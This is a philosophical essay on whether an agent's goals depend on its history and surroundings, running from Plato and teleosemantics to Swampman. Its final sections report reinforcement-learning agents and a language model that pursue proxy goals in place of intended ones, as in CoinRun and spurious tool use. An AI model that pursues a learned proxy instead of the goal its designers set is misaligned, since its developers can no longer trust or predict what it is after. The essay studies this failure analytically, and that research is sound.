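Plato described a kind of partial understanding that might apply to everyone. In the *Republic* (505d–e), Socrates says that many people would settle for what only seems just, but nobody is satisfied with what only seems good. Every soul, he says, pursues the good and does everything for its sake, sensing that the good exists but unable to say adequately what it is.

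In the *Gorgias* (466–468), he draws a surprising conclusion from a similar idea. His opponent Polus admires tyrants because they can kill, banish and rob whomever they want. Socrates replies that tyrants do what seems best to them but hardly anything they want. In outline, his argument is:

1. When someone does one thing for the sake of another, what he wants is the second thing. A patient who swallows bitter medicine wants health.
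2. A tyrant who banishes a man does so because he thinks it will be good for himself.
3. So he wants the banishment only if it really is good for him.
4. If it harms him, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.

Polus could object that the tyrant did want the man gone, and wanted him gone because of a mistake. In ordinary speech he would be right, since we do say that people want harmful things. In the *Meno* (77–78), Socrates himself speaks of people who desire bad things they believe are good, and scholars disagree about whether the two dialogues are consistent. But the *Gorgias* argument does identify an important fact about the tyrant, that he would cancel the order if he learned it would ruin him.

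Suppose two tyrants are duplicates, and each banishes his leading general. The first tyrant's general was planning a coup, while the second's was the only man keeping the army loyal. By Socrates' standard, the first tyrant does what he wants and the second does not. But both are after their own good, and the second is mistaken about how to get it. Internalists already accept that success depends on the world, so this difference between the tyrants does not support externalism.

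To conclude that the tyrants have different goals, an externalist has to assume that what is good for a person can differ between duplicates. It then can't depend only on what is inside him, including what he would approve of on reflection. The externalist also has to assume that the person's want is directed at what really is good for him, much as a wish for gold is a wish for the metal and not for anything that looks like it. Someone who thinks that a person's good consists in getting what he most deeply wants will reject the first assumption.

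Plato would reject part of it too. He thought that the good was independent of anyone's opinion, but also that it was the same everywhere and always. If so, any two duplicates who pursue the good have the same goal:

G(s, E₁) = G(s, E₂) = the good

The duplicate test is limited because it detects only goals that vary with an agent's surroundings. If everyone pursues one unchanging thing that nobody fully understands, that thing lies outside every agent, but changing an agent's surroundings will never change the goal. So even if we can learn much from Plato's claim about our ignorance of our own goals, it does not establish externalism as defined here.

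### Callard's music student

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard examines how people come to understand a value. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music for its own sake. The student still finds the assigned symphony dull, and may have to keep herself awake by thinking about her grade or promising herself some chocolate.

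Callard says that such a student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she has yet to grasp. The reason combines something that appeals to her now, the grade or the chocolate, with the value of the music, which would appeal to the person she is trying to become. Both are needed to explain what she does. If she cared only about the grade, she would be happy to get it without listening, and if she already grasped the value of the music, she would not need the chocolate.

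An argument in the American philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) poses a problem for this account. Paul argued that some experiences change both what a person knows and what she cares about. Before such an experience, she cannot tell what it will be worth to her, so she cannot rationally choose it by comparing its value with that of the alternatives. If learning to love music is like this, the student has no rational basis for pursuing the value of music in particular. She could rationally choose to learn only in order to find out what she would become.

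Callard replies that this treats a long process as though it were a single decision. The student learning to love music listens, notices a theme returning, and listens again with that in mind, each time understanding a little more of what she is trying to learn. Each step can be reasonable given what she understands at the time, even though she could not have justified the whole process at the start. This seems right about music, where progress is gradual, but it helps less with changes that happen all at once.

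Callard also thinks the later self, who has the value, makes sense of the earlier self's efforts. This may suggest that the student's present goal depends on her future. Suppose two duplicate students start the same course with different teachers. One comes to love the structure of a fugue, and the other the differences between performers. If each was after her own later passion from the start, two identical students had different goals on the first day. As with the naming account of the therapist's client, it would be simpler to say their goals were still unsettled.

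A better argument for externalism is that each student may want, on the first day, to hear what her teacher hears in the symphony. If the teachers hear different things, the students are already after different things, although neither could say what they are. Larry's bequest to arthritis research likewise depended on what doctors meant by "arthritis". The argument requires the student to defer to her teacher. She might find that symphonies are pleasant to daydream to. If she concludes that this is what she came for, she only wanted to enjoy herself somehow, but if she thinks she is still missing something, she wanted to hear what her teacher hears. So partial understanding can make a goal depend on the environment, but only when the person relies on something outside her to fill in what she doesn't understand.

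### Which fish would do?

People usually leave out a lot when they say what they want, even when they know what they are after. The philosopher of language Delia Graff Fara discussed this in "Specifying Desires" (2013). In her example, it is true that Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants a fish that is edible and big enough for a meal.

Fara used the example against a standard theory of reports like "Fiona wants to catch a fish". According to this theory, the report is true only if Fiona has a desire whose content is exactly that she catches a fish. A desire is satisfied when its content comes true, so catching any fish should satisfy that desire. The minnow is a fish, but catching it satisfies none of Fiona's desires. Yet the report is true, so Fara concluded that a true report can leave out part of a desire's content.

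David Braun defended the standard theory against Fara in 2015. One possible defence is that Fiona has both a general desire for a fish and a specific desire for a good one, and that the minnow satisfies the general one. But someone who got one of two things she wanted should be a little pleased, and Fiona may just be annoyed that the minnow took her bait.

If the words leave out part of what Fiona wants, her dispositions supply much of the rest. She would throw back a minnow, even if she had never thought about minnows until one was on her hook. The restriction to meal-sized fish can consist in how she would react to various catches, and need not be written anywhere in her mind as a sentence. Her duplicate would react in the same way.

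The world seems to matter more if the fish looks healthy but contains a poison that Fiona cannot detect. She would happily cook it, so her immediate reaction doesn't rule it out as the kind of fish she was after, but she would throw it away if somebody told her about the poison. The lake determines whether the fish is poisonous, though poison matters to her goal because of her own dispositions. If her duplicate catches a safe fish from a clean lake, the two women have the same goal and only the duplicate achieves it.

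The goals themselves can differ between duplicates only if something outside the agents determines part of their content. Suppose Fiona and her duplicate each want a fish they may legally keep, and the minimum length is 30 cm at Fiona's lake and 40 cm at her duplicate's. A 35 cm fish would satisfy Fiona but not her duplicate. As with the two astronauts, an internalist will say that they share the goal of catching a legal fish, while an externalist will say that Fiona is after a fish of at least 30 cm and her duplicate is after one of at least 40 cm.

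Some details of what a person wants may not be settled by anything in her mind or her environment. Fiona might keep a small trout if she were hungry and throw it back if it had begun to rain, and no law or fact about trout determines whether it was the sort of fish she wanted when she set out. This is also a problem for anyone building a machine to serve wishes that people have not spelled out.

The therapist's word "recognition" is just as unspecific. It could mean praise from a manager, colleagues, or a father who never gave any. The client might not care about an automated thank-you message but keep a handwritten note for years. The therapist could learn more about what her client wants by asking about the note than by looking for a better word.

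## Goals fixed by past success in evolution and learning

Fiona's reactions to different catches help settle which fish she wants. We have less evidence about what Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse wants. It runs to anything yellow in a grid where everything yellow has so far been cheese. If its present dispositions don't favour cheese over other yellow things as its goal, perhaps its past does. The mouse runs to yellow things because they have fed it before, and it would never have formed the habit if they had all been plastic.

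Teleosemantics is a family of theories holding that what a state represents depends on the function it acquired through evolution or learning. A history of success might give the mouse a purpose, just as a manufacturer gave the radiator valve its purpose.

### How an effect becomes a purpose

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood. The usual explanation is that pumping kept our ancestors alive long enough to have children, who inherited similar hearts, while the noise made no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most supporters of teleosemantics define functions by what past selection favoured.

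In the 1970s, the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. This definition also covers a man who grips an electrified pole. His grip lets a current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go, so by Wright's definition, the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial. The teleosemanticists Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead required a process of selection.

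With selection included, an effect becomes a purpose in four steps:

1. A state inside an animal tends to produce a certain effect.
2. That effect helps the animal to survive or reproduce, or brings it a reward.
3. Because of this benefit, the animal keeps the state or its descendants inherit it.
4. Producing that effect is now what the state is for.

Evolution may need thousands of generations for the third step, but learning can complete it in an afternoon. (Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of language models is also a selection process of the required kind.)

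A state can have a function without performing it, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. So this account, unlike the view that a valve's goal is whatever room temperature it maintains, allows an agent to consistently miss its goal. Functions can also lapse. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors because they helped with flying, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection.

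The philosopher David Papineau applied this account to desires. He held that a desire is for "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". My desire for food is a desire for food because desires of that type got my ancestors fed, or got me fed when I was younger. Similarly, Millikan held that a state that directs behaviour is about the outcome that the systems responding to it have the function of producing.

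This account works best for desires that have often succeeded. Nobody's ancestors benefited from reaching Venus, and the astronaut has never been there, so it is hard to see how selection could have made Venus her goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to simple desires and beliefs, and so to the concepts in them, which people then combine into new desires. That strategy seems reasonable, but it needs a detailed explanation of how a concept like Venus gets its content. The mouse does not raise this problem, because its habit has succeeded many times.

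### Yellow things, cheese, food or less hunger

Suppose the mouse has made a hundred successful runs. On each, it saw something yellow, ran to it, found cheese, ate it and became less hungry. The fall in its hunger signals then strengthened the habit. Its history gives some support to at least four candidate goals.

| Candidate goal | What supports it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
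| Yellow things | Yellowness guided every successful run | Yellow plastic would not have strengthened the habit |
| Cheese | Every reward came from cheese | Other food would have strengthened the habit equally well |
| Food | Cheese relieved the mouse's hunger by feeding it | A drug that only suppressed hunger would have strengthened the habit too |
| Fewer hunger signals | Their fall is what strengthened the habit | Such falls are rewarding only because, in the mouse's ancestors, they usually followed food |

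The mouse never met plastic, other food or the drug, but we can still ask what would have happened if it had. The American philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy to explain why this matters. The toy sorts balls by letting them drop through smaller and smaller holes, so only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. It selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small red ball would also have got through. In the same way, learning retained the mouse's habit of running to yellow things, but not because they were yellow, and if bread would have done as well, it was not because they were cheese either.

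The remaining candidates for the mouse's goal are food and fewer hunger signals. Learning supports fewer hunger signals, because a drop in those signals strengthened the habit. Evolution supports food, because mice whose hunger fell when they had eaten nothing would have starved. So the two kinds of selection can support different goals in one animal.

Papineau faced a similar problem, because a mouse's desire for food has a chain of effects. The mouse moves, eats, absorbs nutrients and has more offspring, and each of these effects helps to explain why selection favoured the desire. Papineau answered in 1998 that a desire is for the most immediate effect that it contributes as a single component of the animal. The desire gets food into the mouse, but the gut absorbs the nutrients, so absorption is not the desire's own contribution. This seems to rule out the later effects, though it is less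 clear that it rules out movement, which comes before eating. The mouse also needs its legs to get the food, so one could argue that the desire itself contributes only the signal that sets them moving.

If the best answer is that the first mouse is after food, the most obvious pair of duplicates does not support externalism. Suppose a second mouse, with an identical brain, learned its habit from yellow soya pellets that tasted like cheese and were just as nourishing. Both mice kept the habit because the yellow things were food, so both are after food. They would have different goals if one were after cheese and the other after soya.

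### What the frog snaps at

Philosophers have mostly argued about these questions using the example of a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published a study of the frog's visual system, which contains cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects and make the frog snap at them. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, says these cells' activity might represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing.

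Jerry Fodor argued that a frog's evolutionary history cannot determine whether it represents flies or small dark moving things. If all the flies in its ancestors' pond were small dark moving things, and nothing else there was, then snapping at flies helped those ancestors exactly as often as snapping at small dark moving things did. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and if what the frog represents depends on which description we choose, selection has not determined it. The difference matters if someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps. The frog has made a mistake if it represented a fly, but not if it represented a small dark moving thing.

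One reply, based on Sober's toy, is that small dark things that were not food would have done the frogs no good. But neither would food that was not small, dark and moving, because the frogs would not have snapped at it. The visible features and the nourishment both contributed to past success, at different points in the causal chain. Neander showed that this problem is common in biology. An altered form of haemoglobin might spread among antelopes because it increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them climb higher to better pasture. Selection favours the haemoglobin for all these effects.

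Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal, which its visual system produces and its prey-catching system consumes. The signal represents whatever had to be present for the prey-catching system to do its job in the way that benefited the frog's ancestors. That job is to feed the frog, so the signal represents frog food, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Critics object that past success also required the fly to be free of infection and no crow to be nearby, which would give the frog an absurdly detailed thought. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system cannot have the function of signalling their absence.

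Neander looked instead at what causes the signal. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to nourishment, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the signal represents a small dark moving thing, and a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Her account still allows for mistakes, since a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own leg. Neander also drew on detailed studies of toads, in which certain cells respond to wormlike movement whether or not the object is edible. Calling these cells food detectors would make it harder to explain what they do.

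For a theory of goals, we may not have to choose between these answers. Neander's answer is about what a perceptual state represents, which depends on the state's causes, whereas a goal is something that behaviour brings about. A frog could see only a small dark moving thing and still snap at it to get food, and the mouse could be aware only of yellow and still be after food. This seems to be the best way to defend Rajcic and Søgaard's example, because what the mouse is aware of then doesn't settle what its goal is.

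Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes it harder to hold that past benefits determine an agent's goals. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in it so much that they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents a place free of snorf, and the kimu have no desire to see red, even if no living kimu has ever met a snorf.

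The kimu provide a cleaner duplicate test than the two mice. A second population could have exactly the same brains but live in a valley that has no snorf and floods at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the first population would be after a place without snorf and the second would be after dry ground. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run eagerly to join them, which suggests they are after red things. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But people often climb hills just for the view, so seeing red may be reason enough for the kimu.

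It is more natural to say that the snorf explain why the kimu want to see red. People similarly like sweet tastes because sugar nourished their ancestors, but someone who puts sweetener in her coffee to avoid the calories still gets what she wanted. So the benefit that explains a desire is not always what the desire is for. Food is a more plausible goal for the mouse than safety from snorf is for the kimu, because eating relieves the mouse's hunger and so affects what it learns. An internalist will add that hunger and relief are inside the mouse.

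Some philosophers accept that there may be no precise answer in the frog's case. Karl Bergman compares this imprecision to ordinary vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs and desires. The lack of a precise answer would explain why philosophers have disagreed about the frog for so long.

### Bacteria in two hemispheres

The American philosopher Fred Dretske found a simpler case in bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which Kirschvink compares to a three-dimensional compass in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria*. The magnets line the cell up with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes down towards the north in the northern hemisphere. When the water has too much oxygen, northern bacteria swim north along the field, and so down into the mud, where there is less oxygen.

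In the southern hemisphere, the magnetic field slopes up towards the north. If we moved a northern bacterium there without changing anything inside it, it would swim up into water with more oxygen, which could kill it. This is a duplicate test in which we change the surroundings and keep the history. Whether the bacterium's goal is to reach low-oxygen water or to go north, the move doesn't change that goal, though the bacterium now fails at the first and succeeds at the second. Its goal changes only if we identify it with wherever the bacterium ends up, and then the bacterium would be after water that could kill it. So a theory that appeals to history does not imply that goals change whenever the surroundings do.

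To test whether history matters, we need bacteria that steer alike but have different pasts. The native bacteria described in Blakemore, Frankel and Kalmijn's *South-seeking magnetotactic bacteria in the Southern Hemisphere* (1980) steer the opposite way from northern ones, because their magnets are reversed and they swim south to go down. But researchers later found a bacterium in New England, nicknamed the barbell (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, *Magnetic Misfits*, 2006), that also swims south, which takes it up. The barbell and the southern bacteria are not exact duplicates, but both swim towards magnetic south when there is too much oxygen. If the barbell's ancestors did well because of something higher in the water, its steering is for reaching that, while the same kind of steering in the southern bacteria is for reaching mud.

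The appeal to history is more convincing here than it was for the kimu, since we have no reason to think a bacterium enjoys going south for its own sake. But Dretske thought it still left the function of the bacterium's internal magnet unsettled. If we hold a bar magnet above a northern bacterium and lure it upwards to its death, we can say that its internal magnet either misrepresented where the oxygen was or correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both following the field and reaching low-oxygen water, because the bacteria reached that water by following the field. Even if they also had light sensors, we could say that the function of the magnet and sensors together was to detect magnetic north or dim light.

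In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature able to learn any number of new cues for the same thing can determinately represent that thing. No fixed list of cues could then replace it. If we moved the mouse's cheese to blue squares, and later to squares where a bell rings, a mouse that learned to follow each new cue would show that it had not been after yellow things as such. This is a good test, but it relies on a present ability to learn, which any duplicate of the mouse would share. It also seems to imply that innate perception cannot represent distant objects, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. (Artificial agents that learned to follow a proxy can be tested in a similar way, by separating the proxy from the reward.)

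Neander's work on perception suggests an answer that does not require learning. She pointed out that an animal responds to light from an object as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. We can likewise say that the bacterium goes north as a means of reaching low-oxygen water, because going north benefited its ancestors by taking them to that water.

### Shea's task functions

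An animal may find food by several routes, and it would be odd to call food its goal if it could get there only by one fixed sequence of movements. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, therefore combines past success with flexibility. An outcome F is a task function of a system S if it meets two conditions:

1. F is robust, meaning that S produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
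2. Either the past consequences of producing F have stabilized S's tendency to produce it, or somebody designed S to produce it.

Stabilization can happen in three ways. Producing F may have contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems like S. It may have contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F. Or, if S is an organism, producing F may have contributed directly to its survival. For example, *E. coli* bacteria change direction at random when they detect a rising concentration of harmful chemicals. This tends to take them to safety, which helps keep the individual bacterium alive, whatever happened to its ancestors.

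The mouse's run meets both conditions if the mouse can reach the food from different squares and around obstacles, since the food has both rewarded it and kept it alive. Shea uses the word "directly" to avoid counting every step in a chain as a function. When a macaque reaches for a grape, the arm movement and getting the grape both help it to survive, but only getting the grape does so directly. It is unclear how much this restriction helps, though, since absorbing the grape's sugar helps the macaque survive even more directly. Shea could answer that task functions are outcomes produced by the whole animal, whereas only part of the animal carries out digestion.

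The three kinds of stabilization can also conflict. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its brain. Learning makes this stimulation a task function, although it doesn't help the rat survive and is an evolutionary disadvantage. Shea accepts that the rat's task functions may conflict. This seems better than insisting that the rat is really after food, given how determinedly it presses the lever.

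Egan mainly objects to how Shea infers what an animal represents from its task functions. Shea argues that the frog's signal represents nutritious flying objects, because this directly explains how the frog gets nutrients. If we said that it represents little black things, we would have to add that little black things are usually nutritious. Egan replies that the signal's correlations with both are equally real, and that Shea's choice reflects our preference for simpler explanations. She adds that his explanation is simpler only because he has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. If he had described it as catching flies, a different explanation would have been simplest. Her objection is about perception, but it means that we must know what the frog is after before we can use Shea's method to work out what its signal represents.

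### Swampman

All these theories face a difficulty about duplicates with no past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by sheer coincidence, a perfect replica of him forms out of the particles there. Swampman walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing unusual. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on standard teleosemantic theories nothing in him has a function and he wants nothing. Suppose both men are thirsty:

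G(s, Davidson's past) = a drink

G(s, no past) = no goal

Swampman is the purest form of the duplicate test, and most people's intuitions about him favour the internalist. He goes to the tap, and if the tap is dry he looks in the fridge. Wanting a drink explains his behaviour as well as it would explain Davidson's. If experience depends only on the state of his brain, he presumably feels thirsty too, which makes it even harder to believe that he wants nothing.

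Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong. In 1700 people could have imagined water that contained no hydrogen, but that was never possible, because water is H₂O. Similarly, we can imagine a Swampman with desires only because we don't yet know what desires are. Neander adds that in nature anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing. This is a good explanation of why we would attribute functions to his eyes, but a weaker one of why we would attribute thirst to him. We attribute a desire to him to explain what he is doing now, which doesn't require assuming anything about where he came from.

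Papineau instead answers that teleosemantics is about what desires are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. He allows that a Swampman, if there were one, might well have desires of another kind. Peter Schulte objects that if a being without any history could have desires, then having a desire cannot simply consist in having the right history. Papineau's answer also doesn't help the externalist about goals, because if Swampman might want a drink as Davidson does, comparing them no longer shows that their different pasts give them different goals.

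Others have tried to define functions without appealing to history. In Bence Nanay's account, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's thirst would then have a function as soon as he came into existence, and functions would still depend on the environment, since different things would help him in different places. Shea objects that far too many things would help an organism in some circumstances. He also points out that a benefit that hasn't occurred yet cannot explain the organism's current behavior.

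Shea's own theory requires only a little history. He imagines two swamp macaques, one that reaches accurately for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He says that when they first appear, there is no real sense in which one is right and the other wrong. But once the accurate macaque has eaten some grapes, getting them has helped keep it alive and maintain its habit of reaching for them, so getting grapes becomes a task function. Shea admits that this leaves swamp creatures without contents at first, but he finds that easier to accept than the standard view, on which they would have none even after a long life of learning. He also sets aside ordinary beliefs and desires, so his theory does not commit him to saying that a newly formed Swampman doesn't want a drink.

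It is still hard to believe that the accurate macaque was not after its first grape. We may also be able to tell whether the other macaque has failed before either of them has a history. If it looks at its empty hand, looks back at the grape and tries again, it was probably after the grape. If it closes its hand on the air and wanders off, we have little reason to think it was. A northern bacterium in southern waters doesn't react to its failure this way. It keeps swimming upwards, and only its history gives us a reason to say that it is going the wrong way.

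## Trained networks in changed surroundings

Artificial networks are easier to experiment on than bacteria or people, since nobody can rerun a bacterium's evolution or duplicate a person such as Davidson. Researchers can record everything that happened to a network in training, copy its weights exactly and put the copy in any surroundings they like. They can therefore apply the duplicate test to real agents whose histories they know.

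### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of each level. A coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles and monsters in between. The agent is rewarded only for touching the coin.

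In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. In a later version of the paper, they called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its designers intended.

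The agent did sometimes run into the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment to promote their own training method, and their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy of always moving right and sometimes jumping got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it ended up jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

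Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. The more levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agent passed the coin by in the test. Placing it randomly in only a couple of per cent of levels was enough to prevent most of the failures.

Two of their other experiments resemble Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent learned to reach a yellow gem, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck.

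### What the agent was after before the coin moved

In the original training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same actions. Which of them was the agent's goal at that stage?

A theory based on training history supports the view that the agent's goal is the coin. The agent reached it in thousands of different levels, and the reward for touching it strengthened the agent's habits, so getting the coin seems to meet both of Shea's conditions for a task function. Going right also contributed to every success, but only as a means of getting to the coin. On this view, an agent that runs past a misplaced coin has failed to get what it was after.

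We could instead look at what the network's internal states correlate with. The training levels cannot settle this, because the coin, the end wall and the right-hand side always occurred together, but the test levels separate them. Koch and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. On a correlational theory, these results favour the end of the level as the agent's goal, but only if we include surroundings that the agent had not yet met.

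The answer is simpler if an agent's goal depends on its dispositions in all surroundings. The agent was disposed to run past a misplaced coin even before anyone moved the coin. Its weights stayed the same after the move, so on this view its goal did too, and that goal had always been to go right. Koch and colleagues found further support for this when they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

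Of the three answers, this one best predicts what the agent will do, but it leaves us to decide which surroundings count. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned another agent's view of its world upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. We would not conclude that it wanted to get stuck there. So we have to set aside surroundings in which an agent is merely confused, which requires some idea of what it would do if it were not confused.

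### Two networks with the same weights

We can set up a duplicate test that separates the historical theory from the dispositional one. Suppose we train two networks from the same random starting point on the original levels. We reward the first for touching the coin and the second for reaching the place where the level ends, which is exactly where the coin lies. Both networks see the same images, take the same actions and receive the same rewards at the same moments. Every adjustment to their weights is therefore the same, and they finish training as perfect duplicates. According to the historical theory:

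G(s, reward for the coin) = getting the coin

G(s, reward for the end) = reaching the end

If we move the coin, both networks will run past it. The historical theorist has to say the first has failed and the second has succeeded. Unlike Swampman, both networks have a past, so the theorist cannot dismiss the comparison as too far-fetched to matter.

But the two networks' pasts differ only in a line of code, which would have made a difference only in levels that neither network ever played. Supporters of selected functions think that such differences matter. Sober's toy, for example, selects balls for being small, even if the only small balls in it are green. Still, it is hard to believe that an unused part of a rule gave two identical networks different aims. The externalist case is stronger for the mouse, because food keeps it alive whatever rule anyone has written down. The coin does nothing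 for the network except trigger a reward, and the end of the level could do that just as well.

### Misgeneralization by whose standard?

The term "goal misgeneralization" seems to imply that the agent's goal has gone wrong, but its definition only compares behaviour with what the designers intended. Armstrong and colleagues state the definition formally. Let R be the reward function that captures the designers' aim, R′ a different reward function, and π_R the policy that collects the most reward according to R. An agent with policy π misgeneralizes if there is some R′ such that:

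in training: π ≈ π_R ≈ π_R′

in the new surroundings: π ≈ π_R′, but π is not close to π_R

In CoinRun, R rewards the agent for getting the coin and R′ rewards it for reaching the right-hand end. The definition does not mention anything inside the agent. Shah and colleagues say that their version does not require an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. They also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new surroundings, to exclude agents that can't cope there. For a similar reason, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks that an agent with a low score on the true goal does well on the proxy.

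Whether a behaviour counts as misgeneralization can depend on what the designers wanted. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had wanted an agent that finishes levels and used the coin only to mark the finish. An agent that ran past a misplaced coin would then have generalized perfectly. Koch and colleagues make a similar point about the agent that preferred the yellow star, calling its choice undesirable *if* it was supposed to collect gems. So we can agree that an agent has misgeneralized without agreeing on what its own goal was, or whether it had one.

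### Why the reward is not the goal

An agent's reward function doesn't settle what its goal is, because the agent can learn to pursue something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun as an example. The reward there is exactly right, since the agent gets it if and only if it collects the coin, yet the agent learns to go to the end of the level.

This can happen because the reward function is outside the network. The rewards shaped the network's weights, but the network can keep playing after we delete the reward function. Koch and colleagues compare training with human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants. But most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. They want things like food, friendship and love, which used to go together with having descendants.

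Even an agent that can observe its reward may not pursue it. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow a partner that already knew the order. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them.

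An externalist who appeals to training has to say more than that the researchers rewarded a certain outcome. For one thing, they have to explain which part of the causal chain is the goal. A reward without a coin would have strengthened the agent's habits just as well, so learning by itself seems to support the reward signal as the goal, just as it supported fewer hunger signals as the mouse's goal. In the mouse's case, evolution gave us a reason to prefer food. A network has no such evolutionary history, and the nearest substitute is the programmers' purpose. Shea's theory allows for this, because design can take the place of past success in his second condition. But an internalist can reply, as with the radiator valve, that the purpose belongs to its makers.

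The externalist also has to separate ends from means. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and lost reward if a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection, but these earned no reward. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Judged by its history, it was still after apples and safety. But a person who kept buying umbrellas after moving to a desert would probably have come to like umbrellas, and the agent may have come to like shields in a similar way.

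Many agents also go through more than one stage of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had a single target, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents continued to value features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably. A historical theory therefore needs a rule for combining the stages, since using only the most recent target would give the wrong answer.

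Brown and Young also found that the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. They gave each object a score, so that the probability of an agent choosing A over B depended only on the difference between the two scores. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. Some of these objects had colours and shapes that had never earned an agent any reward. If we read an agent's goals directly from its past rewards, we can't rank two such objects, but the agents usually preferred one to the other.

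### Language models that learned the wrong cue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses CoinRun to illustrate goal misgeneralization. Newer experiments have looked for similar effects in language models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematical problems, for which it doesn't. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a web index reference, and rewarded the model only for correct final answers. They then put the tag on school mathematics problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. It got 83.0% of the tagged problems right and 84.4% of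 the untagged ones, so the extra searches would have been hard to notice from the answers alone.

The tag was a proxy for needing to search, much as yellowness was a proxy for cheese, although the question itself contained all the information the model needed. Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, went with factual questions. On harder mathematics, the cue raised the rate of searching by 21.7 percentage points when the association was perfect and by 11.7 points when it held 80% of the time, but had no effect at 70%. In CoinRun, a few exceptions in a hundred made a large difference, whereas here the cue still had an effect with twenty exceptions in a hundred. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model for each condition.

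It is also doubtful that this model had the wrong goal. It still tried to answer the questions and usually succeeded, so it seems to have learned an unnecessary way of pursuing the right goal. The effect disappeared when the researchers penalized searches that a second language model judged unnecessary.

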